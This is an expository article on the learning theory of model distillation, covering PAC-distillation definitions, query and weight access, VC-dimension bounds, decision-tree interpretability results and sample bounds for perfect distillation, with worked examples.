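# The learning theory of distilling one model class into another

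## Distillation as a learning problem: definitions and kinds of access

Model distillation replaces a trained machine-learning model with another, usually smaller or simpler, that behaves almost the same way. Engineers use it to get a model that costs less to run. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained models compute, use it to get a model that a person can read. The learning theory of distillation covers both uses. It studies how much data and computation it takes to replace a model from a source class, the set of models that might be distilled, with one from a target class, the set of allowed replacements.

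### Where the idea comes from

The search for readable replacements is the older of the two. In 1995 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree (a flowchart of tests) to imitate a neural network. They treated this as a learning problem in which, unusually, the algorithm can get more data whenever it needs it by making up inputs and running the network on them. On a heart-disease data set, the extracted tree gave the same answer as the network on 94.1% of test cases. They called this rate of agreement fidelity. The tree's accuracy, meaning its agreement with the true diagnosis, was 81.8%, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for a tree that the standard program C4.5 built directly from the data. The theory of distillation is about fidelity, not the accuracy of the source model.

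The use of distillation to reduce the compute needed to run a model starts with *Model compression* (Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006), which compressed large ensembles, which can contain thousands of classifiers, into smaller and faster models, usually without much loss in performance. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the practice its present name and trained the small model on "soft targets", the large model's full list of class probabilities instead of only its top answer. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match the soft targets. Distillation has since been applied to language models, as in *PACED* (2026), where a model with 1.7 billion parameters learns from the token-by-token outputs of a model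 from the same family with 8 billion.

Hinton and colleagues proposed thinking of a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and the theory adopts this view. People tend to identify the knowledge with the model's parameter values, which makes it hard to see how the model could change form and keep what it learned. Under the mapping view, a network and a flowchart that give the same answers are the same model, even if they have nothing in common inside.

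None of this early work establishes when distillation must succeed or what resources it requires. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) defined distillation precisely enough to prove results about it.

### A four-bit network, and three ways to write it down

Suppose a trained neural network takes four bits, x1 to x4, and always outputs x2 if x1 is 0 and the opposite of x3 if x1 is 1. Nobody could see this rule by glancing at the weights, which are a long list of decimal numbers.

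The rule can be written as a short decision tree. A decision tree is a binary tree in which each internal node tests one bit and each leaf carries an output. This tree has x1 at the root, x2 and x3 below it, and four leaves. The depth of a tree is the largest number of tests on any path, so this one has depth 2. Its size, the number of nodes, is 7.

A literal is a bit or its negation, and a clause is an AND of literals, such as "x1 and not x3". Every path that starts at the root defines a clause. The path that goes to x1 = 1 and then to x3 = 0 gives "x1 and not x3", and the tree outputs 1 there. Paths may stop before they reach a leaf, and the path of length zero gives the empty clause, which is always true. The example therefore has seven clauses, one for each node:

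- the empty clause
- "x1" and "not x1"
- "x1 and x3" and "x1 and not x3"
- "not x1 and x2" and "not x1 and not x2"

These are the intermediate results of the tree's computation. They matter later because we can sometimes find them inside a network if each is a linear function of the network's internal activations.

The rule never uses x4. A Boolean function of d inputs that depends on only k of them is a k-junta, so this rule is a 3-junta. A junta can be written down as a list of its relevant bits and a truth table over them, which here has 2³ = 8 rows. A tree of depth r tests at most 2^r − 1 different bits, and any k-junta can be written as a tree of depth k that tests its k bits one after another.

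A list of weights, a tree with seven nodes, and a table with eight rows all describe the same function. Distillation converts one of these descriptions into another.

### Learning and distilling, side by side

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) founded the theory now called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. Inputs are drawn at random from an unknown distribution D and labelled by an unknown function f from a class F. The learner receives n random inputs with their labels and must output a function g from a class G. The error of g is the probability that g and f disagree on a fresh input from D. The learner succeeds if, for every f in F and every distribution D, the error is at most ε ("approximately") with probability at least 1 − δ ("probably"). Valiant's main definition was narrower, since the random examples were all positive and the output could have no false positives,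 but he also described the two-sided version.

PAC-distillation changes one thing. The algorithm receives f itself.

In the table, S stands for the n random inputs, f(S) for the list of their labels, and A for the algorithm. The probability is over the draw of S.

| | PAC learning | PAC-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | the distribution D and the function f | the distribution D |
| Given | S and f(S) | S and f |
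| Output | some g in G | some g in G |
| Guarantee, for every D and every f in F | Pr[ error(A(S, f(S))) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ | Pr[ error(A(S, f)) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ |

For learning, F is the concept class and G the hypothesis class. For distillation they are the source class and the target class.

In the four-bit example, suppose the learner draws 0110 with label 1, 1010 with label 0, 1101 with label 1, and 0011 with label 0. The rule "output x2" fits all four examples but disagrees with the network on a quarter of the 16 possible inputs, so its error is 1/4 if D is uniform (all inputs equally likely). A learner can only keep drawing examples until one contradicts the rule. A distiller can run the network on 1110, where the network outputs 0 and the rule gives 1, and reject the rule immediately.

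Distilling is never harder than learning, because a distiller given S and f can run f on every input in S and pass the labeled inputs to any learning algorithm. Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, describe this as using f to simulate PAC learning. Any guarantee for learning F with hypotheses from G therefore also holds for distillation, with the same number of samples and the extra time it takes to evaluate f. The goal of the theory is to find cases where the distiller can do much better than this.

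Distillation is trivial when the source class F and the target class G are the same, because the algorithm can return the source model f unchanged, with zero error and no samples. In ordinary learning theory, F = G is a common assumption, and learning can still be difficult under it.

When the classes differ, two difficulties remain. One is the computational work of converting the model from one representation to the other. This is easy for the four-bit network, since one can run it on all 16 inputs and then search every tree of depth 2. For a network with 100 input bits, running it on every input would take about 10³⁰ evaluations.

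The other difficulty is statistical and comes from the unknown distribution. Suppose the replacement must be a tree with a single test, which cannot match the four-bit network on every input. If nine inputs in ten have x1 = 0 and the other bits are fair coin flips, then "output x2" has an error of 5% and "output the opposite of x3" an error of 45%. If nine in ten have x1 = 1, the errors swap. The network's weights contain no information about which case holds, so the distiller has to learn it from samples.

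The choice of inputs also matters when distilling real models. Boix-Adserà's later paper, *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025), reports experiments that distill a middle layer of a small language model into a "mixture of experts", a layer with many small parts of which only a few are active on any input. On activations from real text, the mixture matched the original with fewer active neurons than an ordinary small layer needed. That advantage disappeared on Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance, even though the source model and target class were the same.

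### Settling for the best available match

With single-test trees as the target and uniform inputs, no algorithm can get the error on the four-bit network below 25%. The definition above would simply call this a failure for any smaller ε. The agnostic version of PAC-distillation asks for something that is always meaningful, namely to come close to the best member of the target class:

Pr[ error(A(S, f)) − (smallest error of any g in G) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

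With ε = 0.05, an output with 30% error would now count as a success. The name comes from agnostic learning, which relaxes PAC learning in the same way. Shalev Ben-David and Shai Ben-David had already studied the task in 2011 for the case where the source may be any function.

Perfect distillation is the opposite extreme, where the target class can match every source model to any desired accuracy. The four-bit network and the class of depth-2 trees are an example. The two regimes behave very differently, so it matters which one a theorem covers.

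### What the learner gets to see

"Access to f" can mean several things, and much of the theory depends on which.

With **labeled examples**, the learner sees random inputs and the model's outputs on them, but cannot choose the inputs. This is the setting of PAC learning, and the four labeled strings above are an example.

With **query access**, the learner chooses inputs and sees only the outputs. Theorists call these requests membership queries. Valiant's original model included both kinds of access, with a routine called EXAMPLES for random data and one called ORACLE for queries. The usual modern formulation, as in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), keeps the definition of PAC learning and adds an oracle for f.

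A learner can use queries to run controlled experiments on the four-bit network. The input 0110 gives 1 and 1110 gives 0. These inputs differ only in the first bit, so two queries prove that x1 matters. With a hundred bits, random examples would seldom include two inputs that differ in exactly one bit. Proving that a bit does *not* matter takes more queries. Flipping x4 in 0110 doesn't change the output, but it might for another input, so a learner who knows nothing else about f has to test the flip under all eight settings of the other three bits.

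With **weight access**, the learner receives the model's full description. It can run the model on any input, so it can do everything a query learner can. It can also compute the representation map φ, which sends an input to the vector of the network's internal activations. For example, if one hidden neuron in the four-bit network is active exactly when x1 = 1 and x3 = 0, then a single coordinate of φ represents a whole clause of the tree, which a query learner would have to infer from outputs.

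Boix-Adserà's definition of PAC-distillation gives the algorithm access to the source model's weights, but the algorithm need not use them. TREPAN had access to the whole network but used only queries. Craven and Shavlik considered this a strength because the method then works on any architecture, and even on models that are not networks. Someone copying a model behind a commercial interface can only query it.

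In principle, access to the weights can make a function easy to learn when it cannot feasibly be learned from queries. Valiant pointed to cryptography for an example. If a function encrypts messages with a secret key, and the cipher is secure against an attacker who can choose messages and see their encryptions, then no efficient algorithm can learn even an approximate program for the function from queries. An attacker who is given the function's description, including the key, can simply copy the program. This example assumes that such ciphers exist, and it is extreme because the description contains the key in plain form. A trained network's weights determine what it computes, but extracting that computation efficiently requires some further structure.

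### Samples, running time and VC dimension

Sample complexity and running time measure the resources needed for learning or distillation. Sample complexity is the smallest number n of random inputs that suffices for error ε with failure probability at most δ, with no limit on computation. Running time is the number of steps, including evaluations of the source model. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) deliberately separates the two, and its basic definition of learnability does not even require the learning function to be computable. A proof that few samples suffice may therefore provide no usable algorithm.

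For a finite class, a short argument bounds the number of samples that learning needs. Trees of depth at most 2 on four bits compute 166 different functions. Suppose the learner outputs any of these that agrees with all n labels. A function whose error exceeds ε agrees with one random label with probability below 1 − ε, so it agrees with all n with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most 166 such functions, so the chance that any of them agrees with all n labels is below 166·e^(−εn). This is at most δ once n reaches ln(166/δ)/ε. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 82 examples, more than the 16 possible inputs, because the bound covers every distribution and random draws repeat. A distiller with access to the network needs no samples, because it can compute all 16 outputs itself.

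Counting a class's members doesn't work when the class is infinite, so learning theory uses the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of inputs if its members can label that set in every possible way, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Intervals on a line, which label a point 1 if it is inside and 0 if it is outside, have VC dimension 2. They can label any two points in all four ways, but they can't shatter three points, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

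Depth-2 trees on four bits shatter the six inputs 0100, 0010, 0001, 1100, 1010 and 1001. Put x1 at the root, so that each branch receives three inputs, and in each of the three a different one of x2, x3 and x4 equals 1. To single out one input, test its bit. To pick two, test the bit of the third and reverse the outputs. For all or none, use a leaf. The branches are independent, so all 64 labelings are possible. Shattering eight inputs would take 256 functions and there are only 166, so the dimension is at most 7. (It is in fact 6.)

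Blumer and colleagues proved that a class is learnable from a number of samples that does not depend on the distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is d, then max( (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε) ) examples are enough, and the learner can choose any rule from the class that agrees with all of them. In agnostic learning the requirement grows to roughly (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², and it cannot be much lower. These bounds are for a learner that does not know at the start which function in the class is the right one. A distiller does know, so it needs as many examples only if not knowing the distribution is enough by itself to make them necessary.

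## When a small decision tree can match a model

Distillation can succeed only if the target class contains a good match for the source model. A decision tree that matches the model well may not exist, or may have to be far too large to read. No distiller can overcome these limits, even with unlimited samples and computing time.

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) studied when a small decision tree can match a model in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*. They consider a concept c, which is any function that labels each input 0 or 1, and a class H of simple yes/no tests. An H-based tree is a finite decision tree whose internal nodes all use tests from H, and its depth measures its complexity. For the four-bit network, H contained the test "is x1 equal to 1?" and the same test for each of the other bits. H can also contain thresholds on a single measurement, or halfspaces,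 which test whether the input lies on a given side of a flat boundary, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three.

They define three properties:

- c is **approximable** by H if, for every distribution P and every ε > 0, some H-based tree has error at most ε. The tree can have any finite depth.
- c is **interpretable** by H if, in addition, a single function f bounds the depth: for every P, a tree of depth f(ε) is enough once ε is sufficiently small. How small may depend on P.
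- c is **uniformly interpretable** by H if depth f(ε) is enough for every P and every ε.

Bressan and colleagues proved that if H has finite VC dimension, then either c is not approximable, or it is approximable but no f bounds the depth, or there is a constant κ, depending only on c and H, such that a tree of depth at most κ achieves any error ε under any distribution. So although f is allowed to grow arbitrarily fast as ε shrinks, whenever some f bounds the depth, a constant does too. There are no intermediate cases where the best bound grows like log(1/ε), like 1/ε, or exponentially.

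"Interpretable" is a generous word for this, because κ could be a million.

### A disk and three sets of tests

Let c be the classifier that labels points inside the unit ball 1 and points outside it 0. In the plane, the unit ball is a disk of radius 1.

Suppose H contains only halfspaces defined by tests of the form "is the first coordinate at least t?". The points (0, 0) and (0, 2) then pass the same tests, although the first is inside the disk and the second is outside. If P puts probability 1/2 on each point, every tree has an error of at least 1/2, so the disk is not approximable.

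When a tree can split on any halfspace, the depth it needs to tell the inside of a circle from the outside with error ε can depend on the distribution P. Bressan and colleagues point to a variant of the nearest-neighbor rule, which gives each point the label of the closest stored example. This variant is known to approach the correct labels under any distribution, and it divides the plane into cells with straight edges, which a tree of halfspaces can reproduce. They expect the number of cells to grow without limit as P concentrates near the circle, but only sketch this. For a direct proof, let P pick a random direction from the center, then choose with equal probability between a point just inside the circle, at radius 1 − α, and a point just outside, at radius 1 + α. A tree gives both points the same label, and so gets one of them wrong, unless one of its lines passes between them. Because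 the circle curves away from any straight line, for small α each line separates the two points in at most a fraction of about 0.64√α of the directions. A tree of depth 4 has at most 15 lines. With α at one millionth, these separate the points in fewer than 1% of directions, so the error is above 49%. For any fixed depth, a small enough α keeps the error close to 50%, so no function of ε alone can bound the depth.

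Suppose there is a margin, so that no inputs fall between radius 1 and radius 1 + μ. A polygon then fits in the gap, and a tree can test its sides one at a time. An octagon is enough for μ = 0.1, and a 23-sided polygon is enough for μ = 0.01. With the margin, the disk is uniformly interpretable, because the tree makes no errors under any distribution that respects the margin and its depth depends only on μ (and on the dimension, for balls in higher dimensions).

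Many neural networks also belong in the constant-depth case when H contains all halfspaces. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. Once we know which neurons in the earlier layers are on, a neuron's sum is a linear function of the network's input, so a halfspace test determines whether it is on. Testing the neurons one after another gives a tree whose depth is at most the number of hidden neurons plus one. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this kind of exact conversion, including for convolutional and recurrent networks. The trees are hard to read because they get large and each test combines many input features. The paper uses them to compute how much each feature matters to the network, and reports that scaling remains a problem for tasks such as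 image recognition.

### Why any guaranteed depth collapses to a constant

The proof begins with a much weaker requirement, called weak approximation. There must be some depth d at which H-based trees can achieve a fixed error a little below one half, say 40%, under every distribution. In general the allowed error is 1/2 − γ, so γ = 0.1 in this example.

Suppose no such depth exists, as for the disk without a margin. Then for every depth there is a distribution on which all trees of that depth have error above 0.4. Given a proposed bound f, we choose such a distribution for depth f(0.4 × 2^(−n)) for each n = 1, 2, 3, ..., and mix these distributions, giving the nth one weight 2^(−n). A tree with error at most 0.4 × 2^(−n) on the mixture has error at most 0.4 on the nth component, so it must be deeper than f(0.4 × 2^(−n)). The bound therefore fails on a single fixed distribution at arbitrarily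 small ε, so c is not interpretable.

Suppose instead that some depth d does work. Let U be any finite set of inputs, and consider a game in which one player picks an input from U and the other picks a tree of depth at most d. The first player wins if the tree mislabels the input. For any distribution the first player uses to pick inputs, the second player has a tree that mislabels the input at most 40% of the time. Von Neumann's minimax theorem lets us swap the order of play, so there is a fixed random mixture of trees that mislabels *every* input in U with probability at most 40%, which means that at least 60% of the mixture votes for the correct label on each of these inputs.

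The mixture may contain an enormous number of trees, so the next step is to replace it with the majority vote of a few trees, r of them, drawn from it at random. The vote is wrong on any particular input with probability at most e^(−2rγ²). With γ = 0.1, this bound shows that 346 trees can be right on all of 1,000 inputs, and 691 on all of a million. This number still grows with the size of U, but the growth can be avoided if H has finite VC dimension. The class of depth-d trees built from H then has finite VC dimension too, and so does the "dual" class, in which the inputs label the trees. A uniform convergence theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis then provides r trees whose votes closely match the mixture on all inputs at once, where r depends on the VC dimension, γ and d but not on the size of U.

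A single tree can compute the vote. We build it by replacing every leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second, every leaf of the result with a copy of the third, and so on, then labeling each final leaf with the majority of the r answers along its path. This tree has depth at most rd and is correct on all of U.

The argument so far has not used P. Trees of depth at most rd also form a class of finite VC dimension, so for any P and ε there is a finite set U on which every such tree's error is within ε of its error under P. The stacked tree has zero error on U and therefore error at most ε under P. A smaller ε requires a larger U, but r doesn't depend on U, so the tree doesn't get deeper.

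The requirement to be right 60% of the time applies to every distribution, and simple tests can meet it for surprisingly few functions. *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* (da Cunha, Larsen and Zou, 2026) bounds the size of a set of points on which a class can weakly approximate every possible labeling. For single-feature thresholds with 100 features and an allowed error of 47.5%, the bound is on the order of 200 points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Any larger set has some labeling that these tests cannot approximate within the allowed error.

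When H has infinite VC dimension, weak approximation still guarantees a tree with error at most ε and depth at most (d/2γ²)·ln(1/(2ε)). The construction comes from boosting, which combines many barely useful rules into an accurate one, and it grows the tree in phases. In each phase, it reweights the inputs that reach each leaf so that both labels are equally likely, then attaches a depth-d tree with error at most 1/2 − γ on the reweighted inputs. Each phase multiplies an upper bound on the error by at most 1 − 2γ². With d = 1 and γ = 0.1, the depth bound is 196 for an error of 1% and 311 for 0.1%. Nobody knows whether a constant depth is always enough here too.

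The theorem gives no algorithm and no bound on the number of samples, and Bressan and colleagues don't address either. The minimax theorem shows that a good mixture of trees exists but not how to compute it, and U has to represent a distribution that the distiller doesn't know.

### Combining tests finitely many times

Bressan and colleagues also describe the three cases algebraically. For example, let the inputs be the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, … and the concept be "the number is 0".

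Suppose H contains the tests "is it 1?", "is it 2?" and so on, but no test for 0. Put probability 1/2 on 0 and spread the rest evenly over the numbers from 1 to 1,000. A tree of depth 10 can rule out only ten of these numbers, so its error is at least 49.5%. With a longer range, the error gets closer to one half. The concept is not interpretable, but it is approximable, because for any fixed P enough tests will cover nearly all of the probability. Bressan and colleagues use this example to prove that the middle case occurs.

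Now let H contain the test "is the number between 1 and n?" for every n. For any P and any ε, a tree with one test is enough if n is large enough. The depth can therefore stay at 1 as ε shrinks, but the tree has to keep changing if every number has positive probability, because then no single tree works for all ε.

The general result uses three operations on H. The algebra Alg(H) contains every function built from H with finitely many ANDs, ORs and NOTs, which are exactly the functions that H-based trees compute. The σ-algebra σ(H) also allows countably infinite combinations. The closure of a class adds every concept that single members of the class can approximate arbitrarily well under each distribution. A concept is approximable exactly when it is in the closure of σ(H). If H has finite VC dimension, a concept is uniformly interpretable exactly when it is in the closure of the H-based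 trees of some fixed depth.

When there are only countably many possible inputs, these conditions simplify. Approximable concepts are those in σ(H), and interpretable ones are those in Alg(clos(H)), the finite combinations of limits of tests. "Is it positive?" is a limit of the interval tests, and negating it gives "is it 0?". The only new limit of the single-number tests is the test that always answers no. Finite combinations of those tests therefore yield only finite sets of positive numbers and their complements, which do not include the set containing only 0.

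### How large the constant can be

Every function of k bits has a tree of depth k that tests one bit at a time, so every such function is in the constant-depth case. But the tree can still be very large. For example, parity is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. If a path has tested fewer than k bits, exactly half of the inputs that follow it have odd parity, so a correct tree must test all k bits on every path, which takes 2^k leaves. For k = 20 that is about a million leaves, although a neural network with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons can compute the same function.

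Allowing errors barely reduces the size of the tree that parity needs. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) proves that a tree with accuracy 1/2 + γ on parity over uniformly random inputs needs size at least γ·2^k. For 20 bits, even 51% accuracy requires more than 10,000 nodes. This depends on which tests the tree can use, since if the class H included parity itself, one test would be enough. Another common function, whether a path connects two nodes of a graph, also has no polynomial-size tree.

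Linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, can also be hard to match with single-feature tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues place groups of four points along a diagonal line in the plane, two just above it and two just below. Each horizontal or vertical cut splits the sequence of groups in two and leaves nearly equal numbers of both labels on each side. With n points, a tree of size s has accuracy at most 1/2 + 4s/n. The line stays the same as n grows, so by the trichotomy this classifier is approximable but not interpretable. The same result holds when the line and points are scaled down to fit in a small square.

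A margin fixes this, as it did for the disk. Suppose all features are between −1 and 1, the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, and the weighted sum is always at least γ away from zero. Moshkovitz and colleagues show that, under any distribution, some single-feature test then has accuracy of about 1/2 + γ/2. For binary features, this follows by averaging. On each input, the features that point to the correct label have at least (1 + γ)/2 of the total weight, so some feature is right at least that often. In a majority vote of three bits, for instance, γ = 1/3, so under any distribution one of the bits agrees with the majority at least two thirds of the time.

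Boosting turns this into a tree of size (1/ε)^(O(1/γ²)), which doesn't depend on the number of features. The exponent makes this bound weak in practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues measured margins on 13 data sets, after removing the points that a linear classifier got wrong, and only five were above 0.01. At γ = 0.01, 1/γ² is 10,000. On the same data sets, a standard tree-learning algorithm produced trees averaging 11 to 414 internal nodes. The comparison is loose, because those trees had to predict the labels in the data, which they did with 67% to 100% accuracy, rather than match a linear model. Still, it suggests that the worst-case bound is a poor guide to the tree size needed on typical data.

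For ensembles, which let many trees vote, the bounds are more exact. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, show that a single tree can reproduce an ensemble on every possible input, with depth at most the sum of the individual trees' depths. The construction stacks the trees, as in the proof of the trichotomy, and for some ensembles no shallower tree exists. Komusiewicz, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles*, show that ℓ trees with s tests each can be combined into one tree with (s + 1)^ℓ − 1 tests, and that growth exponential in ℓ is sometimes unavoidable.

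The simplest case of the lower bound is a majority vote of 21 bits, which is an ensemble of 21 trees with one test each. Consider the inputs where the vote is 11 to 10. Flipping any of the 11 winning bits would reverse the result, so the input's path through a single equivalent tree must test all of them, and no two of these inputs can share a leaf. There are 705,432 such inputs, so the tree needs at least that many leaves. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) proves that random forests have no polynomial-size translation into an OR of clauses. A decision tree is easy to write in that form, with one clause for each leaf labeled 1, so forests have no polynomial-size translation into trees either.

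Vidal and colleagues also tested ordinary forests. Finding the smallest equivalent tree is NP-hard, but their algorithm did so for forests of ten trees of depth at most 3, trained on six data sets. The shallowest equivalent trees had average depths between 6.0 and 12.5, while the general bound allows 30. Some still had many leaves. On a breast cancer data set they averaged 2,279, compared with 61 in the whole forest. When the researchers removed every split that had no training data on one side, 36 leaves remained, and accuracy on new cases fell only from 95.3% to 94.6%. Most of the large tree had reproduced the forest's votes on kinds of input absent from the training data, where PAC-distillation would not require a match.

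## How many samples are needed when an exact match exists

In perfect distillation, very few samples are enough to make up for not knowing the input distribution.

Boix-Adserà calls a source class F perfectly distillable into a target class G if, for every ε and δ above zero, some algorithm distills F into G with error at most ε and failure probability at most δ. The same G must work for every ε and δ. The constant-depth case of Bressan and colleagues' trichotomy is an example, where G is the class of trees of depth κ.

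### Finitely many inputs

If there are N possible inputs, the guarantee covers the uniform distribution with ε = 1/(2N). A single mistake would give an error of 1/N, so the output makes no mistakes. F is therefore a subset of G, and the distiller can return f without drawing any samples, though rewriting f in the target's form can still be computationally hard. For the four-bit network, N is 16, so a tree with an error of 1/32 or less on uniform inputs must be right on all 16.

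The result covers many real cases. For example, there are finitely many 28 × 28 images with 256 gray levels (256^784 of them), so perfect distillation between classifiers of such images never requires data. But the assumption that an exact match exists is strong. A class of small networks usually can't compute everything that a class of large networks can, so ordinary model compression meets the condition only if the source class is restricted to large networks that compute something a small one could.

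### Countably many inputs

The set of finite binary strings is countably infinite. Let F contain all functions that label each string 0 or 1, and let G contain the finite lookup tables, which output 1 on a finite list of strings and 0 on all others. No table matches parity on every string, so F is not a subset of G and the distiller can't always return f.

For any perfectly distillable pair on a countable input space, Boix-Adserà proves that ln(1/δ)/ε samples, rounded up, are enough. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 300. The algorithm works as follows:

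1. Before sampling, fix finite sets X₁ ⊆ X₂ ⊆ X₃ ⊆ … that together contain every input. For strings, Xₘ can be all strings of length at most m.
2. For each m, G contains some gₘ that agrees with f on all of Xₘ. This is the argument for finite input spaces again, with the uniform distribution on Xₘ.
3. Draw n samples, find the smallest m for which Xₘ contains them all, and output gₘ.

In the example, the distiller finds the length of the longest string in the sample and outputs a table that is correct on every string up to that length.

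The output can be wrong only on inputs outside Xₘ. A set is "too small" if more than ε of the probability lies outside it. If no set is too small, the algorithm can't fail. Otherwise, there is a largest set that is too small, because the sets eventually include every input. The algorithm fails only if all n samples land in that set. Each sample lands there with probability below 1 − ε, so the chance of failure is below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn) and therefore at most δ. With ε = 0.01 and 300 samples, (1 − ε)^n is about 0.049.

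The samples only show how far out the inputs go, so the bound on how many are needed doesn't depend on F or G, which both have infinite VC dimension in the example.

*A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017) uses the same kind of rule for a related problem, and its argument also bounds the average error here. If we draw one extra sample, it can fall outside the chosen set only if it lies further out than all n others. By symmetry, the probability of that is at most 1/(n + 1), so with 300 samples the average error is at most a third of a percent.

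### An example that needs this many samples

Boix-Adserà shows that the bound is tight, up to a constant, using a simple pair of classes. The inputs are the natural numbers. F contains only the function that is always 0, and G contains the threshold functions gᵢ, where gᵢ(x) is 1 if x > i and 0 otherwise. The error of gᵢ is the probability that x exceeds i. For any one distribution, a large enough i makes this error as small as required, but the distiller has to pick i without knowing the distribution.

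Take any algorithm that draws n samples, and run it on the distribution where every input is 1. It outputs some threshold i, perhaps a random one, and we can choose a number M so large that i is almost always below M. Now move slightly more than ε of the probability from 1 to M. With probability of about (1 − ε)^n all the samples are still 1, so the algorithm behaves as before and picks a threshold below M. Its output is then wrong on M, and the error is above ε. Keeping the failure probability down to δ requires (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, which means n has to be about ln(1/δ)/ε. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 298 samples are too few and 299 are enough. (The formula gives 300 because it uses the slightly looser e^(−εn).)

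The source class here has one member and the target class has VC dimension 1, so the difficulty comes entirely from the unknown distribution.

Other pairs need fewer samples. For example, G could contain the functions 1(x = j), each of which outputs 1 on a single number, instead of the thresholds. G would still lack the zero function, but a distiller could pick j at random from 1 to 2,000 without drawing any samples. Fewer than 100 numbers can have a probability above 1%, so the error would exceed 1% with probability below 5%. In general, Boix-Adserà uses this trick with 1/(εδ) candidates.

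### What a learner pays for labels

A learner who sees only labeled examples from F needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension of F. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, proved that this many are also enough, up to a constant factor, closing a logarithmic gap that had been open for decades. Hanneke's learner outputs a majority vote of functions in F, which may not itself belong to F. Bousquet and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, studied when a learner that must output a member of the class can do as well, and for some classes it can't. A distiller must also output a member of a fixed class, but this doesn't raise the bound for perfect distillation on a countable space.

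The number of samples needed for learning includes a term d/ε that distilling avoids. A proof in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) shows where this term comes from. It takes d + 1 inputs that the class shatters, gives one of them probability 1 − 4ε, and divides the remaining 4ε equally among the other d. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, each rare input has a probability of 0.00004. A sample of 300 contains about 12 rare inputs, so the learner has to guess the labels of the other 988 or so. If the labels are random, it needs about 17,000 examples to see half of the rare inputs and bring its average error down to 1%. A distiller can instead compute all 1,001 labels by running the model.

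Large networks have much higher VC dimensions. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) with L layers, W parameters and inputs of length T has VC dimension at most on the order of LW·log(TW), and that some architectures nearly reach this bound. The paper simplifies attention so that each position uses only the highest-scoring positions. For 12 layers, 100 million parameters and 1,000 tokens, the formula gives about 40 billion, ignoring constants. Learning to 1% error could then take trillions of labeled examples in the worst case, though real training data is rarely that unfavorable. The distillation bound stays at 300, provided the target class can match every one of these transformers.

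Knowing that G can match F doesn't reduce the number of examples the learner needs. In *Comparative Learning*, Hu and Peale (2022) consider a learner who knows that the labels come from a function in one class and has to compete with the best function in another. The number of examples depends on the size of the largest set that both classes shatter, which can be finite even if both VC dimensions are infinite. In perfect distillation, though, G matches every function in F on every finite set, so it shatters every set that F shatters. The size of the largest set they both shatter is therefore the VC dimension of F.

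### Limits of the theorem

Boix-Adserà presents these results as support for a division of labor in which a large institution trains models on huge amounts of data and smaller groups distill them with few resources. The theorem supports this only with respect to the number of samples. In the lookup-table example, if f is parity and the longest string in the sample has 100 bits, the table has about 10³⁰ entries, which is too many to store.

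The fixed target class is another restriction. In practice, people often accept a larger tree or circuit to get a smaller error, and Boix-Adserà leaves that case open. The theorem might apply if G included trees of every size, but it would give no information about the size of the resulting tree.

The paper's informal summary states the result for "model classes of countable size", but the theorem assumes countably many inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't cover thresholds on the real line with rational cutoffs, which form a countable class on an uncountable input space. It does cover the set of all functions on the natural numbers, even though that class is uncountable.

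With uncountably many inputs, knowing that good matches exist may not settle whether any finite number of samples is enough. Ben-David and colleagues studied a problem that amounts to distilling the function "always 1" on the interval from 0 to 1 into functions that output 1 on only finitely many points. They allow only distributions that put all their probability on countably many points, so a match exists for every distribution and every ε. Whether a distiller can find it from a finite sample depends on the size of the set of real numbers. A finite number of samples suffices if the continuum hypothesis holds, which says that this set has the smallest uncountable size, but in some other models of set theory no finite number does. The standard axioms of mathematics therefore don't determine whether a finite number suffices. This has little practical importance, since digital inputs are countable,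 but it shows that the assumption of countable inputs is more than a convenience.

### Spending labels on a richer class

So far we have assumed that the trained model is already available. Training it also takes labeled examples, and distillation can reduce the number needed. *Access to Unlabeled Data can Speed up Prediction Time* (Urner, Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz, 2011) gives an algorithm for learning a predictor from a class H of fast or readable models, such as linear classifiers. The algorithm uses the labeled examples to learn a model from a richer class H′, labels a large unlabeled sample with that model, and trains a member of H on those labels. If the rich model has error ε₀ and the final predictor's error on the rich model's labels is within ε₁ of the lowest achievable in H, then its error on the true labels is within 2ε₀ + ε₁ of that of the best model in H.

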